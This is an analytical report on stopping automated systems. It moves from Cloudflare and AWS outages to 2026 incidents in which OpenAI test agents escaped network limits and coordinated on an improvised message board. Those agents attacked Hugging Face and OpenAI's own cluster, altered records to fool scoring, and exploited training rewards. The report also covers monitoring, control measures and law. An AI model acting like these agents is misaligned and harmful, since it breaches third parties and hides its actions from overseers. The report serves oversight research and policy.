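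Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11 UTC, 24 minutes after the outage began, and all traffic recovered within a minute. The repair went out through the same fast channel as the fault, so sending every instruction in stages would have slowed recovery. An operator can keep a fast channel for returning to a known working state and send new changes through a slower one. Turning off a type of rule for the first time would then go through the slower channel as a new change, even when the tool is familiar.

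Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, still strongly favours kill switches because every system eventually behaves in ways its operators didn't expect. The outage supports testing these switches on each kind of function they may have to stop.

### Automation that Amazon had to switch off

On the night of 19 October 2025, automation caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and then got in the way of recovery. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, relies on DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. One program regularly draws up a plan of which addresses to use, and three independent copies of a second program put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of those copies interfered with each other:

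1. The first copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually slow to apply it.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service in the region.

The automation couldn't repair the resulting inconsistency. Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses 2 hours 37 minutes after the outage began. Having three copies protected AWS against losing one, but all three had the same design error.

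Full recovery took almost 12 more hours. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost its registrations with the physical servers that host them. It tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

An automatic safeguard then made things worse by taking working capacity out of service when health checks failed on new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. Engineers solved this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, can remove this way.

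Such a limit makes sense because a health check tests one machine at a time. If 2 machines in 100 fail the check, removing them does little harm. If 60 fail together, a shared cause is more likely than 60 separate faults, and removing them would leave the other 40 with two and a half times their usual load. Automatic rerouting can also fail to send traffic to where there is spare capacity. Google Cloud reports that this happened during an incident in its us-west1 region, where the network became congested.

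AWS switched off the two programs that managed DynamoDB's addresses worldwide until it could fix them. This prevented the same fault from recurring, but engineers temporarily lost the automation they normally relied on to handle hardware failures and add capacity.

### February 2026: stopping the fault didn't restore the data

Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. On 20 February 2026, a new automated task began deleting these blocks from Cloudflare's records. It was supposed to delete only the blocks customers had asked to remove. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task left a value blank in its request, and the address system returned the full list of blocks.

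An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then, Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 address blocks, and customers' services on those addresses had become unreachable. The task worked through the list gradually, so stopping it spared the rest. Cloudflare had written the task to replace a risky manual process, as part of its programme to prevent outages.

Many customers could restore service themselves by announcing their addresses again. About 300 address blocks had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to rebuild those settings and send them to every machine. They finished at 23:03 UTC. Cloudflare gives a total duration of 6 hours 7 minutes, but its own timeline shows the impact starting at 17:56, which would make the duration 5 hours 7 minutes.

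The task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute on average. A rule that paused it after 50 blocks would have stopped it in a little over two minutes, before anyone had noticed a problem. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker of this kind for changes that are too fast or too broad. It would still have to allow large but legitimate withdrawals, perhaps with a person's approval.

### When a rollback works

Stopping a fault and recovering from it took very different amounts of time in these outages:

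| Outage | Fault withdrawn or main repair made | Recovery | Main obstacle to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 min | about 10 days | Crashed machines needed repair by hand |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 40 min | up to 2 h 40 min | Restarts overloaded a database |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min | Backlogs and faulty health checks |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min | Services needed restarting |
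| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 min | 25 min | None after the reversal |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 min | 5 h 7 min | Deleted settings |

Reversing the change restored everything almost at once only in December. That change had altered a setting but left customers' data and the machines intact, and the channel for sending instructions still worked. A rollback is much less useful if the fault has deleted records, crashed machines or completed trades. Operators then need separate backups or repairs, and a limit that acts before the damage is done.

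Rollback tools also have to work when the main system doesn't. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its own security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. Google didn't post a public notice until about an hour after its June crashes began because the outage had also taken down its status page.

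Cloudflare says it has since created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) also describes staged releases for configuration changes and new rules for handling files its software can't read. The software keeps using the last good file if it has one. Otherwise, each service either carries on without the missing function or stops, depending on which would do less harm. For example, traffic can reasonably continue without bot detection, but a payment system should refuse payments if it can't check that they are permitted.

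Cloudflare claims these changes would have avoided its November and December outages. This is plausible because both began with configuration that reached the whole network at once, but it is the company's own assessment. Keeping the last good version would not have helped Knight, because its old code was dangerous under the new settings. Operators therefore have to test the old version under current conditions before relying on it, and stop the system if it fails the test.

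## AI failures of 2026 and how long they went unnoticed

Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its faulty router, but senior staff could see the unwanted position growing. In several AI incidents of 2026, the company running the system didn't realise what the system had done until days or weeks later.

The table below separates the date an operator noticed an incident from the date it told the public or the authorities. Disclosure dates are easier to find, but using them alone can make detection look slower than it was. All the cases come from OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Times here and below are in UTC.

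| Incident | System acted | Noticed | What stopped it | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | from April | by 30 July | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | late May, by one team | OpenAI took a shared server offline on 5 July | August |
| OpenAI's agents access an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | — | 10 September, to the government |
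| OpenAI's agents take over that shared server | 26 June | alert on 27 June, full investigation on 5 July | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July | August |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by Hugging Face by 13 July, by OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face cut network access; many agents had already finished | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents attack its own research cluster | 19 July | alert at 12:03 that day | OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 | August |
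| An OpenAI agent breaks its network restrictions in training | 20 September | by 25 September | OpenAI stopped the training run | by 25 September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended each agent to work alone, without direct internet access.

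The fullest accounts are OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched eventually used it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

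According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some steps of the attack were very fast. An agent first extracted secret settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. But the agents didn't run their first command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, about eleven and a half hours after the first leak. They then gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

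Hugging Face later counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running unauthorised code on a real company's system might do harm. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a deadline of six minutes. Only a person already watching the exchange could have stepped in.

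### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals. Staff had cut off network access before the last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, so they had noticed the attack within 58 hours of the first leak.

Hugging Face could have noticed the attack sooner. According to noze, several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have delayed its response.

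Noticing the intrusion didn't immediately end it either. The agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The attack was also weakening because many agents' test runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the runs didn't end in response to it.

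Hugging Face ran AI agents over its logs to reconstruct what had happened and finished in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because the safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own machines.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its research network. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

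OpenAI's alert therefore came more than eight days after the first leak. The agents triggered it with an attack on OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, a day after discovering it, so most of the delay in this case was in noticing. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. Some delay before disclosure can be reasonable, because announcing a weakness before it is fixed may help other attackers.

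The dates for OpenAI's own detection rest on the company's account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but OpenAI's investigation was outside their scope. OpenAI's timeline also differs from Hugging Face's in places. For example, it puts the agents' first running of code on a third company's system, on 9 July, about four and a half hours later.

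### Warnings that didn't lead to a stop

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of unauthorised internet access.

The next warning came from an automatic security tool, which raised an alert on 27 June, a day after agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the shared server. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's staff had judged a true warning harmless two weeks before the attack, whereas US officers in November 1979 had correctly dismissed a false one because they could compare it with working sensors.

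The agents' heavy use of the server crashed it late on 4 July. OpenAI investigated on 5 July, found that agents had taken over the server, and shut it down. The company rebuilt the server with some of the weaknesses removed and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

The leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or its significance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests, but the behaviour that had led agents to exploit them remained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

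Defenders also can't rely on a server crash to alert them to an intrusion. An intruder that leaves everything working can stay unnoticed much longer than one that causes an outage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

### Would a faster stop have helped?

In the attack on OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July, staff began stopping the tests 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of a machine and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. An automatic stop at the time of the alert could have prevented most of this.

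OpenAI had no alert to act on, so a faster shutdown alone would not have protected Hugging Face. If an alert had come at the first leak and people had taken 5 hours 34 minutes to begin the shutdown, as they did on 19 July, it would have started at 10:12, almost six hours before the first command ran on a Hugging Face server. That could have prevented much of the damage, but it would have been too late to keep the first credentials off the message board.

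This suggests that detection, which includes recognising what an alert means, mattered more than reaction speed in the Hugging Face attack. The 27 June alert came about a day after the agents took over the server, and a faster shutdown mechanism would not have helped once staff had decided not to use it.

Automatic monitoring also worked in some cases. The 19 July alert came before the agents did most of their damage that day, and Hugging Face's monitoring found an intrusion that OpenAI had missed. After the September training incident, OpenAI stopped the run and reported it within five days.

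OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitoring examines agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking systems outside the test. However, OpenAI was assessing its own system on an incident it had already studied, and the warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

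Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Some agents tried to alter the records of their actions to deceive the test's scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs or monitors read. Both can be true if the monitors read a separate copy. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents weren't trying to deceive people, but an altered record could still mislead a human investigator.

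### Shutdowns that took days and pauses that took weeks

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on the afternoon of 19 July and had blocked all new runs by the next day. In the early hours of 20 July, staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

Shutting down the models themselves took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models mainly responsible for the attack had ended. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the first tests were stopped, it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut that down too. Even a company that controls the computers can take a long time to stop a model if it doesn't have a complete list of where the model is running.

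The companies then paused some of their other work:

| Pause | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests after the July server takeover | about 2 days |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, announced on 18 August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, reported on 31 August | several weeks |
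| OpenAI's other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, announced by 25 September | until it is confident in additional safeguards |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environments, which gave the company a reason to pause training as well as testing.

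All these pauses were human decisions made after an incident. They could give staff time to repair safeguards and make another failure less likely, but they were far too slow to interrupt an attack. Their usefulness also depended on what staff did during them. The two-day pause in July ended before the people in charge understood the problem, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

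### The incidents nobody has found

These cases can't show how long a typical AI incident goes unnoticed, because they include only incidents that somebody discovered. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack found that agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services during the attack, and for a few more in other tests. Without that review, those cases might not have been recorded.

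Recent incidents are especially likely to be missing from the record. A September incident could appear in it by early October only if someone had noticed and disclosed it within weeks. An incident like the Medicare access, which took at least six weeks to notice, might still be unknown. So a string of recent cases that companies caught quickly would be weak evidence that detection had improved.

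The number of undiscovered incidents can be estimated as

undiscovered incidents = new incidents per week × average weeks before discovery

If a company had one incident a week and took ten weeks on average to notice each, about ten would be undiscovered at any time. Halving the delay would halve that number without preventing any incidents. Nobody knows the real rate, and the recorded average delay is shorter than the true one because it omits incidents that are never discovered.

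What is known about these failures also depends on the victims' resources. Hugging Face had round-the-clock responders and enough computing power to analyse more than 17,000 events with an open AI model on its own machines. A smaller organisation might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI would then have had no published attack to compare with the credentials it found.

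## Building automatic stops for AI systems

If a company can go days or weeks without noticing what its AI agents did, it can't solve the problem by having a person approve every action in advance, because there are far too many actions.

### The review load

Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. Suppose each agent acts every 10 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. Both rates are assumptions. The agents then take 3,000 actions a second, and keeping up with them requires

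3,000 × 30 = 90,000 reviewers at any moment

Staffing the reviews around the clock with people who work 40 hours a week would take about 378,000 employees. If the agents waited for each approval, 22,500 reviewers on duty at a time would be enough, but the agents would work at a quarter of their normal speed.

In practice, people review much less than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve actions automatically more often than new users do. Over three months, the agent's longest uninterrupted runs also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. OpenAI says its researchers often run several agent sessions at once. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

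A software monitor can check every action, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes. At the assumed pace, the agents take about 259 million actions a day. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them (also assumed) raises about 260,000 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, 90 people on duty around the clock could check them all. But if one action in ten million is harmful, at most 26 of the day's alarms are real, or about one in 10,000, so the reviewers are likely to develop approval fatigue.

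A second automatic check can reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. If it dismisses 99 per cent of them, about 2,600 a day remain. It will also dismiss some real alarms. If each check catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and their errors are independent, people will see alarms for about 90 per cent of those actions.

### Kinds of stop and what a false one costs

Operators can stop a single action, an agent, or a whole model:

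| Stop | What sets it off | What it stops | Cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending or rate limit | Spending or the number of actions reaches a set figure | Further actions of that kind | A legitimate job finishes late |
| Narrow permissions | The agent tries something outside its permitted list | That action | The task fails or waits for a person |
| Pausing one agent | A monitor flags its behaviour | One session | Lost time, or a job left half done |
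| Revoking credentials | Signs that someone has leaked or misused a key | All access that depends on the key | Other programs lose access until staff replace the key |
| Pausing all agents | Many alarms at once, or one very serious one | Every agent on the system | All users lose the service |
| Rolling back a model | Results worsen after a release | The new version | Users lose its improvements, and software built for it may fail |
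| Halting a training run | Dangerous behaviour, or a missing safeguard | Further training | Idle computers and a later release |

Spending limits and narrow permissions work even if nobody recognises that anything is wrong. An agent that can spend $10 an hour and goes unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend can waste at most $600. But 30,000 agents could each stay within that limit and together spend $300,000 an hour, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. A rate limit doesn't help when a single action can do the damage, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider. To prevent that, the agent should have no permission to send files outside the company.

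Pausing one agent causes little disruption unless false alarms are frequent. At the assumed rates, an agent would run for about 2 hours 47 minutes on average between false alarms. If each alarm paused it for half an hour, about 15 per cent of the agents would be idle at any moment. To keep that share at 1 per cent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 18,000.

Pausing every agent needs a different trigger. The same monitor raises about 180 false alarms a minute, so a rule that acted on any single alarm would stop the whole system almost immediately. If the false alarms are independent, the count typically varies by about 13 (√180) either way, so a rule that pauses every agent at 300 alarms a minute would almost never act by chance. A faulty update that doubled the false alarms would still trigger the pause, much as one bad communications link triggered several seismometers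 in Nevada.

Revoking an access key can stop an agent from using it even after the agent has copied it to another machine, because the service itself rejects the key. However, staff have to know which keys the agent holds. Keys that expire after 15 minutes limit the damage even if no alarm goes off, but long legitimate jobs then have to keep renewing them.

A rollback helps if the fault is new, but it doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions. Halting a training run usually loses little work because developers save copies of the model along the way. The main drawback is delay. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for two weeks costs about $6.7 million if they rent for $2 an hour each.

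### What OpenAI says it uses

OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that can work alone for very long periods, then paused access when the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor OpenAI added before restoring access. The monitor follows the model's whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

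The agent doesn't act while the user decides, so the user has time to think. But the user also wants the task finished and may dismiss an inconvenient alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt less.

For training and testing, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slower process. Simple detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

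Under this rule, people pause the activity when in doubt. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff left a test running after a true warning. People still have to carry out the pause, and OpenAI doesn't describe what happens if nobody answers the page. A timer that paused the activity automatically after 30 minutes would cover that case.

An agent that acts every 10 seconds can take 360 actions in the two half-hours. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a stop an hour after the first leak would have come too late to keep credentials off the agents' message board, but it would have come well before the first command ran on a Hugging Face server.

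OpenAI estimates that monitoring models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. That may be reasonable for a company training the most capable models, but it gives competitors a reason to monitor less.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run in August while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. This resembles a safety case, a method safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under this method, a training run could not start until the developer had made the argument, and it would stop if new results contradicted something the argument relied on. For Astra, a model that might have critical cyberattack abilities, OpenAI introduced a compulsory behavioural test before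 wider internal use.

A developer that judges its own safety case has a commercial reason to accept it. The safety case is more convincing if the developer writes down beforehand which results would stop the run, because a bad result is then harder to explain away.

### Where the analogies break down

Traders may react to the trigger for a market halt, a hypothesis known as the magnet effect, and a capable AI model might also react to the conditions that would stop it. Past false-alarm rates are therefore a less reliable guide for AI than for earthquakes, which don't react to alarm triggers.

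Copies of a model share its weaknesses. If two monitors each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions independently, 0.25 per cent get past both, but if the second is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, 5 per cent do. This matters because OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor built on a different model from the agent should share fewer of its mistakes, and a simple spending limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

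An automatic stop for an AI agent has to act before an irreversible action, such as a payment, takes effect, whereas braking a train still helps after an earthquake has begun to shake it. An operator could hold every outgoing payment for ten minutes so that a monitor has time to cancel it. The delay creates warning time that wouldn't otherwise exist, but it also slows every legitimate payment.

Stopping also isn't always safe. A stationary train can usually wait for help, but patients still need their medicines if a hospital switches off the AI that schedules doses, and a power grid must constantly match supply to demand. These systems need something to take over, such as a simpler program that keeps to known safe settings until staff arrive. Suppose a hospital needs 40 people to do the AI's work by hand, and has enough staff during the day but only 10 at night. Stopping the AI at night would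 then be dangerous, however well the switch works.

A company that supplies the same model to many hospitals may not know which of them can manage without it. It could ask each customer to test its fallback in advance, and cut off access in stages if the danger allows.

### Flash wars and flash crashes

Automated systems can also trigger one another. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre illustrates this danger with the stock market flash crash of 2010. In what he calls a "flash war", opposing states' autonomous weapons respond to each other in ways neither side intended, and the fighting escalates before commanders can intervene. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel bad trades, but no one has similar authority over two opposing militaries, and a strike can't be undone.

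Two automated systems that respond to each other can escalate quickly even if each overreacts only slightly. If they respond once a second and each response is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the response after a minute is about 300 times as strong as the first (1.1⁶⁰). If each response is 10 per cent weaker, the exchange has almost died out by then. Limiting how strongly a system may respond can therefore matter more than adding a stop button that takes a minute to reach.

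Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that states have for decades fielded weapons, including Patriot and the Phalanx naval gun, that can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person approving each shot. Sceptics can point out that none has started a flash war. However, many of these systems defend a ship or base against incoming weapons, so their record is little evidence of what would happen if two autonomous forces faced each other. Commanders have good reason not to field weapons they can't control, although fear of a faster enemy gives them a reason to do so anyway.

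AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has crowded out more realistic threats. It responds to a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That figure is weak evidence for the risk of a flash war because the study examined models' choices in simulated crises, not fast interaction between weapons.

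Research on markets gives a more direct view of how AI systems interact. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji used reinforcement learning to train simulated trading programs. The programs learned to keep their profits high by competing less, without communicating or agreeing to do so. A monitor that examined each program separately might find nothing wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a simulated market of language-model traders and raised the concern that similar models could respond to the same news in the same way. Both studies used artificial markets, so they show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in real markets.

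The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in April 2025 that firms relying on the same AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. The International Monetary Fund recommended in October 2024 that authorities and trading venues adapt circuit breakers, or design new ones, for crashes that AI trading might cause.

A market circuit breaker works because trades pass through a small number of exchanges that follow the same rule. AI agents act through thousands of companies' systems and have no equivalent to those exchanges. The nearest substitutes are the model's developer, the cloud companies that run the model and the payment networks it uses, but each can stop only the part it controls.

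### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This wording allows for the possibility that simply cutting the power may be dangerous. But the article doesn't require the stop to be automatic, and a person who isn't watching can't use a manual one in time.

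The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). In July, Representatives Lieu and Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. Regulators drafting the rules would have to consider milder steps first, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to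 a backup or earlier version. They would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

California's government published a rival plan in November that would require developers to have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would work with cloud companies to prepare these procedures, which would cover training runs, agents and users' access. In the plan, the government concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to stop.

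Both proposals would let officials order a shutdown:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may order a stop | After an incident has occurred | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| During a challenge | The order stays in force while the government reconsiders | The order takes effect at once, but a court can suspend it |
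| End of the stop | No rule | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe |

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* is the source for the details of California's orders and reports that the plan needs legislation to take effect. UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches* reports that in 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with mechanisms for stopping models.

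The federal bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents within "structured testing", and the July agents were taking a test, though a court could decide that an attack on a real company fell outside it. The bill also applies to companies that make the model in question available to others, whereas the agents ran mainly on research models. The companies' own rules have similar limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU law, covers models in public use but only some risks from models it uses internally.

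### Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want kill switches but have not settled who would use them, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

The developer can usually act fastest and knows the most about its systems. But it loses revenue in a shutdown and may misread the warning, as OpenAI's staff did in June. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supporters of the federal bill also say that no law guarantees a developer can shut its system down. California's plan lets the company act first. The state would step in if the company refused to contain the system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

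Opponents of an AI kill switch fear it more than the failures it is meant to stop. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the scenarios behind the federal bill as science fiction. The headline exaggerates, but a mistaken shutdown order could do serious harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model and had no working fallback.

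On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has this power but no coherent standard for using it.

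Government orders are also too slow for a danger that develops in minutes. They suit cases where a model remains dangerous for days while its developer refuses to act. For faster failures, the developer has to authorize a monitor or the engineer on duty in advance to stop the system. It makes sense to let many people pause one agent or a test, and fewer cut off a service the public depends on.

A restart can wait longer than the two days OpenAI allowed in July, and the person who decides shouldn't be the one who loses most from the delay. An outside auditor could approve the restart, but auditors also depend on the companies. A METR staff member told California's senate that they feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California's expert panel suggests the state could assign auditors to companies.

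Officials may have the opposite bias, since they would be blamed for restarting a model too early but lose nothing by waiting. Under the federal bill, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request fails if the government doesn't answer within five days. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company gets a first reply.

California's test, that the danger has passed, is difficult to apply because a stopped model produces no new evidence about its behaviour, so someone has to run it under restrictions first. OpenAI did this with its long-running model by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. One of them was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on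 its machine if the command had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.
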